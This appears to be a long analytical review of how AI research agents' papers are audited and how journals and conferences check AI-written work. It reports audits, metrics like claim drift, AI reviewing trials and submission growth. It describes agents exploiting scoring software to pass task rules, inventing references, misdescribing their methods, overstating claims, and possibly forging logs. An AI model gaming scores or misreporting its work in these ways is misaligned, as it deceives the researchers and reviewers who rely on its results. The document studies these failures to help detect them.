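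- *Scores.* The auditors rerun the submitted program and compare the result with the paper. They allow a difference of 1%, or three standard deviations if that is larger.
- *Task rules.* A language model judges five times whether the program cheats, for example by exploiting the scoring software, and the majority decides.
- *References.* Software looks up each entry in several scholarly databases.
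- *Method.* A language model compares the method section with the code. Only a fundamentally different algorithm counts as a mismatch.

Five agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, each worked three times on each of five problems from computer systems research, such as reducing the cost of copying data between clouds. Each agent produced 15 papers. The score check leaves out one problem because its scores depend on hardware speed.

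| System | Scores that held up | Papers that broke task rules | Invented references | Method matches code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI Scientist, version 2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |

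The four other systems invented up to 21% of their references. As few as 42% of their scores could be confirmed, and between 20% and 80% of their method sections matched the code, depending on the system.

Reference errors are the clearest example of a problem that good records prevent. DeepScientist had tools for searching the literature but used them in none of its 15 runs, and wrote its references from memory. The AI Scientist, which looks up references before it writes, invented none, and neither did ScientistOne. AutoResearchClaw's three errors are all the same entry, which lists a real paper under the wrong title and came from a list supplied with the software.

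The accuracy of method sections also depends on what the writing agent can access. AutoResearchClaw's writing stage has no access to the program's logic, so it invents plausible descriptions. One of its papers credits the result to three techniques that are not in the code, although the reported score was within 3% of the rerun's score.

The score check counts different faults together. One AI Scientist paper misattributed an ablation's score of 25.39 to a program that scored 22.79. But five of AutoResearchClaw's 15 programs failed when rerun because they needed helper files outside the submission, so its 42% is not the share of its reported scores that were true.

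ScientistOne's own results are slightly too favourable. One of its papers describes a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" that uses a language model to guide its search, but the code is a fixed routing procedure that never calls a language model. The claim verifier may have missed this because it compares method descriptions with the log, not directly with the code.

In another ScientistOne paper, the task was to reorder a table so that a language model could reuse more of its earlier work. The program ordered the columns differently in different blocks of rows and then restored the original column names, exploiting the scoring software's failure to detect this. DeepScientist and AI-Researcher found the same trick. Only AI-Researcher's paper counts as a violation in the table, because the other two received one and two votes out of five. People reviewed the violations the judges flagged but did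 not systematically look for missed ones, so the zeros in that column are uncertain.

The comparison with the AI Scientist is also weak. Meng and colleagues had to adapt the system to problems it was not designed for, and they advise against comparing its results on task rules and methods with those of the other systems. In all 15 runs, the AI Scientist's paper described one program, while the audit examined another that the team's software had selected separately. The team considers the score check still valid, but that check also compares the paper with the separately selected program.

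The same team designed both ScientistOne and the audit, and the systems differ in far more than their evidence tags. The results show that an agent built to pass these checks mostly passes them, but they don't show how much the tags contribute.

An automated reviewer accepted 6 of ScientistOne's 15 papers. Meng and colleagues attribute the rejections partly to exaggerations such as "near-optimal", which the claim verifier does not catch. Their audit does not cover conclusion claims, and they list checking them as an open problem.

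### Correct numbers and unsupported claims

Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) measured numbers and claims separately in *EviGraph*. Their agent, also called EviGraph, maintains a graph that links a research problem to a gap in earlier work, a hypothesis, an experiment, a finding and a claim. It starts writing only when every claim it will keep has a complete chain of evidence. If a link is weak, the agent redoes the faulty item and everything that depends on it.

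In one run, the experiment worked, but the hypothesis was about attention patterns inside a language model, while the gap it was meant to address was about overcomplicated classifiers. The agent replaced the hypothesis, then redid the experiment, the finding and the claim.

| System | Reported values that match the records | Claims with support in the records |
|---|---|---|
| NanoResearch | 96.15% | 14.4% |
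| EviGraph | 87.73% | 37.85% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 53% | 27% |

NanoResearch, another research agent, had the most accurate numbers but the fewest supported claims, so numerical accuracy is a poor guide to the rest of a paper.

The 37.85% seems low for a system that requires evidence for every claim. Ren and colleagues consider it conservative, because the language model that extracts claims from the finished paper also picks up broad or implicit statements that are hard to trace to any record. The agent may also add claims when it turns the graph into prose. Since language models both extracted and judged the claims, the percentages are more useful for comparing the three systems than as error rates.

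Another limitation is that the graph can link a claim to findings that support it but not to findings that contradict it. The inspector is supposed to check for claims that conflict with the results, but one favourable finding is enough to complete a chain.

Other designs grade the support for a claim or have a person approve it. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a writing system that accepts, downgrades or rejects a claim according to the strength of its evidence. In *Paper Pilot* (2026), each claim has a record with its evidence and the name of the person who approved it. The complete register of claims for that paper is also public.

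### XCIENTIST's evidence graph and validation contracts

XCIENTIST, a research agent from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, starts recording evidence when it reads the literature. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an evidence graph built from about 50,000 computer science papers, which stores each paper's methods, limitations, baselines and test conditions, along with word-for-word quotations. The agent uses the graph to develop ideas and plan experiments, so it can look up the conditions under which an earlier finding held.

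Each idea is a list of components, and each component has a role, a source and a proposed test. A *validation contract* governs every step, specifying which files an agent may read and change, what it must deliver and when the step is complete. One agent does the work and another inspects the resulting files, because a written summary does not count as proof. The code must include a way to disable each component, and the plan must contain one ablation for each.

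These rules can limit what the paper concludes. In one study, XCIENTIST designed a long-term memory for language-model agents. The design raised a measure of answer quality from 0.306 to 0.391 and cut the average amount of text per question by 64%. Some components lacked comparable ablations, so the final claim attributes the gains only to the complete system.

In a second study, on traffic forecasting, removing a filter from the model changed its average error of about 1.6 by only 0.0019, so the agent replaced the filter. Removing the replacement raised the error by 0.0042 and made the model less robust to missing data, and Wang and colleagues treat this as support for keeping it. They don't report how much either difference varies across random seeds, so the 0.0042 could be noise too. The claim about the replacement is linked to a real ablation, but someone still has to judge whether that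 ablation is strong enough to support it.

### What the claim drift rate measures

Wang and colleagues define *claim drift* as an unresolved mismatch between a claim that the agent still presents as supported and the claim's source, code or experiment. An agent that changes its method and updates the paper accordingly has not drifted. Their audit examines three relations:

- *Evidence to idea.* The cited source must support what the agent attributes to it. Drift occurs if the agent presents a finding from restricted conditions as generally established.
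- *Idea to implementation.* The design that gets credit for a result must be the one that ran. In an early version of the traffic study, the agent was supposed to add a correction to an existing model but replaced the model instead. Crediting that result to an added correction would be drift.
- *Experiment to claim.* The completed experiments must support the claim's scope, certainty and attribution. Drift occurs if the agent credits one component with a gain that it measured only for the whole system.

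The third relation comes closest to asking whether a conclusion follows, and covers several of the kinds of overreach described earlier.

For each relation, an LLM judge labels every claim as supported, drifted or unverifiable. If D claims have a confirmed mismatch and U are unverifiable, out of N claims that need the relation, then

claim drift rate = (D + U) / N

XCIENTIST had a lower rate than each of three other agents on all three relations in all three research tasks. One of these 27 comparisons shows how to read the result. It concerns the relation between experiment and claim in the memory task:

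| System | Confirmed mismatches (D) | Unverifiable (U) | Claims (N) | Claim drift rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoScientist | 0 | 9 | 19 | 47.4% |
| XCIENTIST | 0 | 4 | 69 | 5.8% |

Neither system has a confirmed mismatch, so the gap between them comes entirely from claims the judge could not verify. If the judge's other verdicts are correct, anywhere from zero to nine of EvoScientist's 19 claims could be mismatched, and the rate is an upper limit on the share of mismatched claims. The name "claim drift rate" is misleading because a system can score 47.4% without any known drift.

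Unverifiable claims are still worth counting, because if only confirmed mismatches counted, an agent could improve its score by deleting its logs. The rate is a useful measure of how easily an auditor can check a system's claims, but by itself it is weak evidence of how often those claims are wrong.

### A second look at the unverifiable claims

The first audit had a fixed search budget, so a claim could be labeled unverifiable even though evidence existed. Wang and colleagues therefore had GPT-6 Astra, with web access, search again for evidence in all 198 unverifiable cases. The table combines the three tasks and relations, so a claim that needs two relations counts twice.

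| System | Cases | Mismatches, first audit | Unverifiable, first audit | Then supported | Then mismatched | Still unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 | 26 | 22 | 1 | 3 |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 | 56 | 39 | 8 | 9 |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 | 65 | 46 | 10 | 9 |
| AI Scientist, version 2 | 122 | 7 | 51 | 28 | 16 | 7 |

In the first audit, XCIENTIST and EvoScientist had almost the same share of confirmed mismatches, just under 1%. For the three other systems, the second search found support for 113 of the 172 unverifiable cases and mismatches in 34. Across both rounds, XCIENTIST had mismatches in 4 of 362 cases (1.1%) and the others had them in 48 of 344 (14%). These counts are better evidence than the original rates that XCIENTIST's claims are more reliable, because they leave out the claims that nobody could check.

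However, XCIENTIST's developers designed the audit and the software that gathered each system's files, and they presumably knew their own system's files best. Each system was also judged on its own claims, so one that makes many modest claims will do better than one that makes a few bold ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from the results whether the graph, the components or the contracts made the difference, or how much the rates would vary if the agents repeated the research.

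People then reviewed 20 selected cases and kept 14 of the labels. They changed five claims from unverifiable to supported after finding the missing run records or results. They also changed one mismatch, the only one the first audit had found for EvoScientist, to supported because they read a sentence about earlier studies less strictly. The 20 cases were not a random sample, so the 70% agreement doesn't estimate the judge's accuracy.

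The mismatches also vary in seriousness. XCIENTIST reported improvements of 1.06% to 1.75% where the results gave 1.05% to 1.76%, and this counts as a full mismatch. It also claimed that one part of a neural network was essential because results collapsed without it. But the test only skipped training that part and left its untrained output in the final prediction, so it could not show how the network would perform without the part. A third claim was that a technique made training more stable, but the evidence was a lower final error, which is a different property.

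The last two are faulty inferences, so this kind of audit can catch some conclusions that do not follow. The number it misses is unknown, because the judge had labelled only five of the 20 reviewed cases as supported.

### A common format for evidence records

Each system described here keeps records in its own way, and Wang and colleagues needed separate software to read the other agents' files. Yin, Du and colleagues (2026) propose a shared format in *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*. Ordinary agent logs list each call to a model or tool in order. A log can have thousands of entries, none of which has to identify a claim or its evidence. In the proposed format, each claim has its own record containing its text, a link to the evidence, the exact value used and each checker's verdict.

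Yin and colleagues, who work at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, suggest five minimum requirements:

- Every final claim, table, figure, experiment log and code version has a permanent identifier.
- The log records each step that produces one item from another.
- A score belongs to the particular item it evaluates, such as one version of the code, and not just to the run as a whole.
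- Claims link to their evidence and, where possible, to the exact value.
- Human interventions and rejected candidates stay in the log.

In one example, an agent writes 87.4 in a draft, but the results table contains 84.7. The log links the claim to the table and records the failed check, both values, and the checker's version. A reviewer can list all failed claims and find this one without reading the model calls. If the agent later corrects the number, the old claim and its verdict remain, because the log only allows additions.

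The format would also help with selective reporting, since a reviewer could see which candidates the agent had rejected. Every final claim must have a link to evidence, a failed check or a label marking it as unsupported. If a laboratory withholds private data, the log still has an entry for them, so a reviewer can tell withheld evidence from missing evidence.

Yin and colleagues recommend digital signatures and similar measures to make later changes to the log detectable. These measures would not reveal a false value that the agent itself wrote into the log. The verdicts in the log are also only as reliable as the checkers that produced them. The log could show which ablations the agent ran, but someone would still have to decide whether they support a causal claim.

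The format is so far only a proposal. Yin and colleagues suggest testing it by having reviewers examine AI-written papers with and without such records, then measuring how quickly the reviewers find unsupported claims and how well they agree on what went wrong. Yin and colleagues also don't settle how finely to divide the work into items, since recording every scratch file would make the claims hard to find again.

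## How journals and conferences check AI-written papers

Developers would have a stronger reason to build such record-keeping into their agents if journals and conferences asked for it. In 2025 and 2026, several venues introduced AI reviews, disclosure rules and interviews with authors. Most of these measures apply to all papers, because editors often can't tell whether an AI wrote a paper. They examine the manuscript or its authors, but rarely the records of the experiments.

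### The AI reviews at AAAI-26

The largest trial took place at AAAI-26, the 2026 edition of a major AI conference. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report that each of the 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human reviews. The AI review gave no score or recommendation and did not replace any human reviewer. Generating all the AI reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper.

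The system read each paper in five stages: story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. The model could run Python code to test the paper's mathematics in the evaluations and correctness stages, and could search the web for related work in the significance stage. The system then drafted a review, checked the draft for unsupported statements and revised it.

The evaluations stage examines the interpretation by assessing whether the experiments are sufficient. The system could also check some of the paper's calculations. Because it received only the PDF, it could not check the method, the selection or where the numbers came from.

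Biswas and colleagues tested the system on 783 errors that a language model had planted in papers from the previous year's conference. The system found 63.9% of them, compared with 42.9% for a single prompt. It found 75.5% of the errors in evaluations. Its lowest rate was 44.8%, for errors about significance. The stage dedicated to significance had found 53.2% of those, so the system dropped some when it compiled the final review. The test did not measure false alarms.

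Authors and committee members also rated individual reviews on a scale from −2 to +2. On average, they rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than the human ones for identifying technical errors and 0.61 points higher for raising new points. They also found the AI reviews more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors themselves.

These ratings measure how accurate the reviews seemed to people who chose to respond, and nobody checked whether the criticisms were correct. The two averages also come from different mixes of people, since authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but 29% of the ratings of AI reviews.

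Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper, which suggests that the AI reviews had a limited effect on decisions.

### AI feedback to reviewers at ICLR

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul et al., 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 commented on human reviews at ICLR 2025. The system looked for vague criticism, questions the submission already answered and unprofessional remarks. One reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system pointed to a table with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead.

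The researchers randomly selected about half of the 44,831 reviews. The system sent feedback on 18,946 of these, and reviewers updated 26.6% of the reviews that received it, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Even if reviewers updated none of the selected reviews that received no feedback, the update rate for all selected reviews would be 22%. Two researchers compared old and new versions without knowing which was which, and preferred the new one in 89 of 100 cases. However, the sample came from reviews in which the reviewer had adopted most of the suggestions.

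ICLR's *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* says the goal is to improve discussion between authors and reviewers, without arguing for or against the paper. Papers in the feedback group were accepted 32.3% of the time, compared with 30.8% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

The experiment therefore did not directly examine the number, the method, the selection or the interpretation. It may have helped indirectly, because nearly half of the feedback asked reviewers to be more specific about a concern with methodology, which could turn a vague doubt about the experiments into a request for a particular ablation. But Thakkar and colleagues did not measure whether reviewers found more errors in the papers.

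Venues still disagree about the use of AI in reviewing. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, barred reviewers in its 2026 evaluations and datasets track from using any language model, but ran an experiment with approved AI support in its main track.

### Technical checks in economics

The American Economic Association uses automated review for a narrower purpose. Rousseau (2026), the association's secretary-treasurer, told members in *Annual Elections and Other Announcements* that its journals would use Refine, one of the commercial reviewers that Litvak tested. Editors will run it only on papers that have a revise-and-resubmit invitation or are under serious consideration for one. They will not use it to judge a paper's importance or to screen submissions in bulk. Authors see the comments and can ignore any they don't find useful.

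Rousseau adds that authors in a pilot strongly favoured the tool, but does not report how many errors it found. The Econometric Society has also started using Refine, according to a company announcement quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Solve for the (Refine) equilibrium* (2026). It is unclear from the announcement at which stage the society uses it.

Checking only promising papers keeps the cost down. Litvak estimated that Refine cost about $50 per paper, compared with $0.30 for GPT-5.5. The check can reveal technical mistakes, including numbers that contradict one another, and covers part of the interpretation. But Refine did poorly on causal inference and generalisation in Litvak's test, and many economics papers draw causal conclusions. Since authors choose which comments to address, an editor also has to notice when they ignore a serious one.

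### Asking authors where the support is

The most important of the *Acceptance Criteria* at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) is whether accurate and convincing evidence supports a paper's claims. If the evidence falls short, authors can run more experiments or scale back their claims. TMLR announced in July 2026 that every submission would also receive an AI review that checks only whether the evidence supports the claims, according to the Chinese news report *AI代写论文露馅？* (机器之心, 2026).

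The same report describes a more unusual check. In August 2026, Nihar Shah, an editor-in-chief of TMLR who had also worked on the controlled tests of Agent Laboratory and the AI Scientist, picked ten papers that were about to be rejected without review and asked their authors for a conversation. One paper's authors withdrew it, another author was too busy, and a third did not turn up.

Shah met the other seven papers' authors and asked about the problem, the notation and the claimed results, then about technical details. For one paper, the author answered everything. For three, the authors could explain the general idea but struggled with the details. For the other three, the authors could not answer basic questions, and one of them could not find where the text presented or supported several key results claimed in the abstract.

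A journal or conference can test an interpretation by asking the author for the passage that supports it. If the author can't find one, the support may be missing, or the author may not know the paper well enough to have checked the conclusion.

The question does not test whether the evidence is sound. The author who had answered everything acknowledged a major error that Shah found in one of the paper's main conclusions. TMLR rejected the paper but invited a corrected or narrower version. An author can also point to the right table without knowing that its numbers came from the wrong run or that the code differs from the described method.

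While explaining the analysis in one conversation, an author unintentionally described selecting a result by p-hacking, in this case by adjusting the analysis repeatedly until the result became significant. A manuscript would probably not have shown this.

All ten papers were already due for rejection, so the results don't show how many TMLR authors understand their papers. The method is also slow. Shah spent 20 to 25 hours on eight papers. Sending the questions in writing would save time but make them easier to evade. Two authors who had failed the basic questions later emailed answers that Pangram, an AI-text detector, rated as 100% AI.

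Shah and three colleagues have since proposed greCAPTCHA, a supervised test with questions generated from the paper and the author's statement of contributions. One type of question covers the conditions under which the method would fail, which an author has to know to avoid generalising too far.

In a trial, 31 researchers answered questions about their own paper and an unfamiliar one. Their scores distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen score on a person's own paper would be higher than one on an unfamiliar paper 90% of the time. The lowest error rate was still about 20%, which is too high to reject papers based on these scores alone. Some participants also said they could not answer questions about parts their co-authors had written.

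### Rules on authorship and disclosure

TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* bar language models from being authors and make the human authors responsible for all content, including anything a model fabricated. The American Economic Review also excludes AI authors and requires a brief description of AI use at submission. NeurIPS accepts only humans as authors, according to *NeurIPS LLM policy on authorship and disclosure* (2026), a third-party summary of its 2025 policy. Agents4Science, however, allowed AI authors.

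Disclosure rules vary more. For its 2026 conference, ICLR required authors to disclose any use of a language model. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* now requires them to describe that use in a section of the paper and answer questions in the submission form. In 2025, NeurIPS required authors to describe the model's use if it was an important part of the method. For position papers, which argue for a view, NeurIPS allowed AI in 2026 only for copy-editing and similar changes.

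Disclosing how AI was used can help a reviewer decide what to check, though it doesn't test whether a paper's conclusions follow from its experiments. A reviewer who learns that an agent wrote the analysis code, for example, has a reason to compare the code with the method section.

Venues can't enforce these rules with detection software alone. According to 机器之心, NeurIPS found that the detector Pangram gave 273 of 971 position papers an AI score of 100%. But changing the length of the passages it examined reduced the share of papers scoring 90% or more from 42.7% to 12.7%. ICLR therefore acted in 2026 only if a senior member of the programme committee found concrete evidence of a violation. Reiter (2026), in *desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity*, also calls it bad practice to reject a paper based only on a detector's result. At TACL, the computational linguistics journal that Reiter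 helps edit, people verify every suspected case.

The preprint server arXiv looks for signs that authors did not check a model's output. In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who heads its computer science section, announced that arXiv would ban every author for one year if a paper contained clear evidence of this, such as invented references or leftover chatbot phrases. After the ban, arXiv will post their papers only if a peer-reviewed venue has accepted them.

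This rule would catch some citation errors and very careless writing, but not a causal claim made without an ablation or a number taken from the wrong run. An agent that looks up its references and removes careless phrases could pass even if its conclusions are wrong. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* cautions that announcing a policy does not show that it works, and finds less direct evidence on how authors adapt to such rules.

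Some venues limit submissions instead. ICLR set a limit of 20 papers per author for 2027, and new authors may submit only one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. The organisers point out that AI systems now let people produce papers without being able to verify the main claims. The limits leave more time for each review, but reviewers still have to check the claims.

### Requirements for logs and code

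Luo and colleagues recommended that venues require logs and code for AI-generated work, but no major venue appears to have introduced such a rule. TMLR encourages authors to submit code for accepted papers, and its guidelines do not mention logs. Agents4Science came closer to the recommendation by auditing submitted code.

Some venues check code or records regardless of who wrote the paper. The Econometric Society's data editor checks whether a paper's reported numbers can be reproduced before final acceptance, according to *econometrica response to reviewers*, a page by Manusights, a company that sells manuscript checks. Springer Nature used software on nearly half a million manuscripts in 2025 to check for data-availability statements and clinical-trial registration, among other things, according to the development blog of the Alignment journal. Comparing a trial's registered outcomes with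 the published ones would test for selective reporting, which confirming registration alone does not do.

The checks a journal or conference can make depend on the files it requests. Reviewers can examine the method using the code and check the reported numbers against the result files. To check how the reported results were selected, they need a record of every run, including the rejected ones. Even with all these files, reviewers must use their judgement to decide whether the results support the paper's interpretation.

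One objection to such a requirement is its cost. Rerunning code, as Yue and colleagues did, costs many times more than an AI review like those at AAAI-26. Reading logs is cheaper than rerunning code, but someone has to investigate each warning. A venue could reduce the cost by requesting records only for papers close to acceptance, much as the American Economic Association does with Refine.

Storage is a smaller problem, though some agents' result files were too large even for Alfaqeeh and colleagues' number checker. Authors could keep the files themselves and submit a hash, a short code calculated from the files that would reveal any later change.

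Confidentiality is a harder problem. Logs can contain patient data or a company's private code, and user names in file paths can identify authors who are supposed to be anonymous. A log in Yin and colleagues' format would at least mark which files were withheld, but reviewers still could not verify the claims that depend on those files.

An agent that invents a result can also write a false log to match, and comparing the files then does not expose the invention, as in Dong's test. To catch this without rerunning the experiment, a venue could require software outside the agent's control to record the runs, but the venue would then have to trust whoever operates that software.

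This objection is strongest in cases of deliberate fraud. It seems to be more common for agents to misdescribe their work unintentionally, and when they do, they leave files that contradict the paper. Requiring those files to be submitted would reveal many of these errors, even if a determined fraudster could get around the requirement.

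## Whether checking can keep up with the number of papers

A rule that makes authors submit their files helps only if someone has time to examine them, and the number of papers is growing quickly. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that the preprint server arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Its staff and moderators also received almost 9,000 support tickets in September 2026. On 1 October, arXiv began limiting each submitter to two new papers a month. It still received a record 42,152 submissions in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

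### How much of the growth comes from AI

arXiv received 30% more papers from January to September 2026 than in the same months of 2025, according to *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?* (Contaldi, 2026). Annual growth from 1997 to 2022 averaged 10%. The paper dates the jump in the rate to between December 2025 and February 2026, shortly after the release of several models that can work on their own for long periods. Mathematics grew most. Excluding papers also listed under computer science, it rose from 3,945 papers in September 2025 to 8,203 in September 2026.

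The timing alone doesn't show that agents caused the jump, but a comparison within particle physics makes this more plausible. Growth in theoretical papers rose from 4.3% to 21.6%, while growth in experimental papers fell from 13.8% to 10.6%. That is what one would expect if agents can derive and write but can't run a particle detector. On the other hand, the one available survey found that mathematicians had been the slowest to adopt a popular coding agent. Contaldi used only submission counts and metadata and did not try to detect AI-written text. (An AI agent carried out the analysis and wrote the first draft.)

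Machine learning, where most research agents work, was already growing fast. In *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, Lee (2026) puts ICLR submissions at roughly 7,000 in 2024, 12,000 in 2025 and nearly 20,000 in 2026. NeurIPS submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025). Contaldi found no jump at the turn of 2026 in two of arXiv's main AI categories, so much of this growth probably reflects AI's popularity as a subject.

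It is also unclear how many people account for the increase. Thomas Dietterich of arXiv said that a relatively small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers, which can delay other people's papers by days or weeks (quoted in Gault, 2026, for 404 Media). In mathematics, however, Contaldi attributes two-thirds of the growth to more authors. That may be why a cap on each submitter did not reduce the total.

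Estimates of the share of papers involving AI depend heavily on what they count. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) looks for words that language models favour, and estimates that models helped with 54% of astronomy papers in 2025 and 87% in the first half of 2026. Authors who declared such help mostly described it as language editing. The paper also cites an estimate of 89% for biomedical papers in late 2025. But according to NTU's *How Much of the Scientific Literature Is Generated by AI?* (2026), only 12.4% of biomedical papers from 2025 contained a passage that the detector Pangram classed as AI-written. NeurIPS ran the same detector on samples of submissions to its datasets track, and the share with at least half of their passages classed as AI-written rose from 5.6% in 2025 to 43.7% in 2026.

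All these figures are about wording, so they don't show how many papers report experiments that an agent ran, or how many of those papers reach unsupported conclusions.

### What a check costs

In Lee and colleagues' benchmark, the nine agents took 1,943 hours to produce 135 papers, or about 14 hours each, and the judge took 63 hours to grade them, or about 28 minutes each. The slower agents account for most of the gap, since GPT-6 Astra's median was 1.3 hours per paper.

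The 63 hours also exclude the time the ten scientists spent on the criteria for the 15 problems. Each set of criteria covered nine papers, but a journal would need a new set for almost every submission, because nearly all the papers it receives address different questions.

A general review of the manuscript needs no such preparation. The prices below come from Litvak's test with 100 planted errors.

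| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Cost per paper | Cost per error found | Cost for 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | $0.004 | $0.001 | $40 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | $0.30 | $0.04 | $3,000 |
| Refine | 57 | about $50 | about $8.77 | about $500,000 |

At these prices, GPT-5.5 could review all of arXiv's October submissions for less than $13,000, while Refine would cost about $2.1 million. The first version of the AI Scientist wrote papers for $10 to $15 each. A GPT-5.5 review costs 2% to 3% of that, and a Refine review costs at least three times as much as the paper. Yue and colleagues paid an average of $14.40 to rerun a paper's code when an experiment finished, about the same as producing an AI Scientist paper. A GPT-5.5 review is cheap partly because it doesn't include opening the code or the logs.

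### False alarms among 10,000 papers

However little the reviews cost, people have to follow up the flags. Suppose a checker examines 10,000 papers, flags 70% of those with a flawed conclusion and also flags 10% of the sound ones. These rates are illustrative, not measurements. The result depends on how many of the papers are flawed:

| | If 30% are flawed | If 5% are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed papers flagged | 2,100 of 3,000 | 350 of 500 |
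| Sound papers flagged | 700 of 7,000 | 950 of 9,500 |
| All flags | 2,800 | 1,300 |
| Share of flags that are right | 75% | 27% |
| Flawed papers among the unflagged | 900 of 7,200 | 150 of 8,700 |

If r is the share of flawed papers, d the detection rate and f the share of sound papers that the checker flags, then

share of flags that are right = r·d / (r·d + (1 − r)·f)

With these rates, half of the flags are right when 12.5% of the papers are flawed. If fewer are flawed, most flags are false alarms. If 30% are flawed, one in eight of the papers that the checker passes is still flawed.

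Nobody knows what share of papers are flawed, and it surely differs between groups of papers. Lee and colleagues' judge failed 84% of agents' papers on integrity, though often for mismatches that may not affect the conclusion. If 84% of the 10,000 papers were flawed, 97% of the flags would be right, but people would have to follow up on 6,040 papers.

The assumed 10% is hard to compare with published false-positive rates because some of the best-known ones count objections instead of papers. In the test by Zubeldia and colleagues, Skepthical had a rate of 2.8% in astrophysics. That was three false objections across 15 papers, so up to 20% of the papers may have received one. GPT-5.5 with the long prompt raised nine false objections across 15 machine-learning papers, so up to 60% of those may have received one. A venue could flag only papers with serious objections, but the test doesn't show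 how many sound papers it would still flag.

Luo and colleagues did count false alarms per project. Even with logs and code, their judge wrongly flagged 22% to 42% of the projects that did not have the failure it was checking for. The judge was an older model, but these rates are well above 10%. Litvak points out that measuring precision properly would require experts to verify every flagged issue, so obtaining the missing figure would take a lot of expert time, just as follow-up does.

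### What human follow-up would cost

Nihar Shah's conversations with TMLR authors took 20 to 25 hours for eight papers, roughly three hours each. If a person also needs three hours to check each flag, the 2,800 flags would take 8,400 hours, or about five years of full-time work. That would cost $420,000 at $50 an hour, compared with $3,000 for the GPT-5.5 reviews. The 1,300 flags would take 3,900 hours and cost $195,000, but a smaller share of them are right, so finding each flawed paper would take about 11 hours of human work instead of four.

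Three hours may be too low an estimate, because Shah was mainly finding out whether the authors understood their papers. Settling whether a conclusion follows from the experiments can require a new experiment.

ICLR needed people to confirm what software had flagged in its 2026 submissions, even though it was looking for nonexistent references, which are much easier to confirm than unsupported conclusions. The software compared the references in 19,525 submissions with bibliographic databases and the web. ICLR (2026) reports that it had a "significant false positive rate". For example, it flagged real papers with foreign titles that the authors had translated into English. Area chairs therefore checked the flagged references, and the programme chairs then checked them all again. At least three people looked at each flagged paper. Far fewer people can judge whether an ablation supports a causal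 claim about a quantum algorithm than can find out whether a reference exists.

### Why checking might keep up

AAAI-26 produced AI reviews for nearly 23,000 papers in less than a day, so computing time is not the obstacle. Automated checks are also easy to repeat, so authors can run them before submission and correct many slips that would otherwise reach a reviewer.

Using several models can reduce both false alarms and missed errors, because the models' mistakes are partly independent. Suppose three checkers each have the illustrative rates above, their mistakes are fully independent, and 5% of the 10,000 papers are flawed.

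| When a paper counts as flagged | Flawed papers flagged, of 500 | Sound papers flagged, of 9,500 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker flags it | 350 | 950 | 27% |
| Any of three checkers flags it | 487 | 2,575 | 16% |
| At least two of three checkers flag it | 392 | 266 | 60% |

Following up only on papers that at least two checkers flag would roughly halve the number to follow up, from 1,300 to 658, and still find more of the flawed ones. At $0.30 per review, the two extra checkers would cost $6,000, far less than the cost of the human time they save.

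Real checkers miss some of the same errors, so the gain would be smaller. If the eleven systems in Litvak's test had missed errors independently, fewer than one error in a thousand would have been missed by all of them. All eleven missed 7 of 100, and those 7 were all omissions. Adding models doesn't help with a fault that they all miss, and a missing control may often be such a fault.

### Why it might not

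The checks that take little work cover only some of the steps from experiment to conclusion. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' number checker certified 23% of the numbers that were real claims, and some agents' result files were too large for it to process. Judging an interpretation still takes an expert, and ICLR notes that establishing whether a paper is correct "can require a huge amount of work".

Many conferences expect authors to review, so reviewing capacity can grow with submissions. But at ICLR 2026, about 20% of submissions had no author who qualified as a reviewer, and ICLR expects a much higher share in 2027. The organisers rejected a quarter of these submissions without review. Although ICLR describes many of the rest as excellent, their acceptance rate was about half that of papers with authors on the programme committee.

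A venue can also pass some of the follow-up work to authors. The chairs of the NeurIPS position-paper track argue that submitting AI-generated text "externalises the cost of verifying that work". For 123 suspect submissions, they asked authors to prove, with a version history, that people had developed the content before an AI edited it. A version history is evidence of who wrote the text, but it doesn't show whether the conclusions hold. For an experimental paper, a venue could instead ask authors which runs support each flagged claim. Authors with good records could answer quickly and reviewers would have to read only the answers, so false alarms would take less time to resolve. An expert would still have to judge the answers about interpretation.

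### Authors and reviewers who adapt

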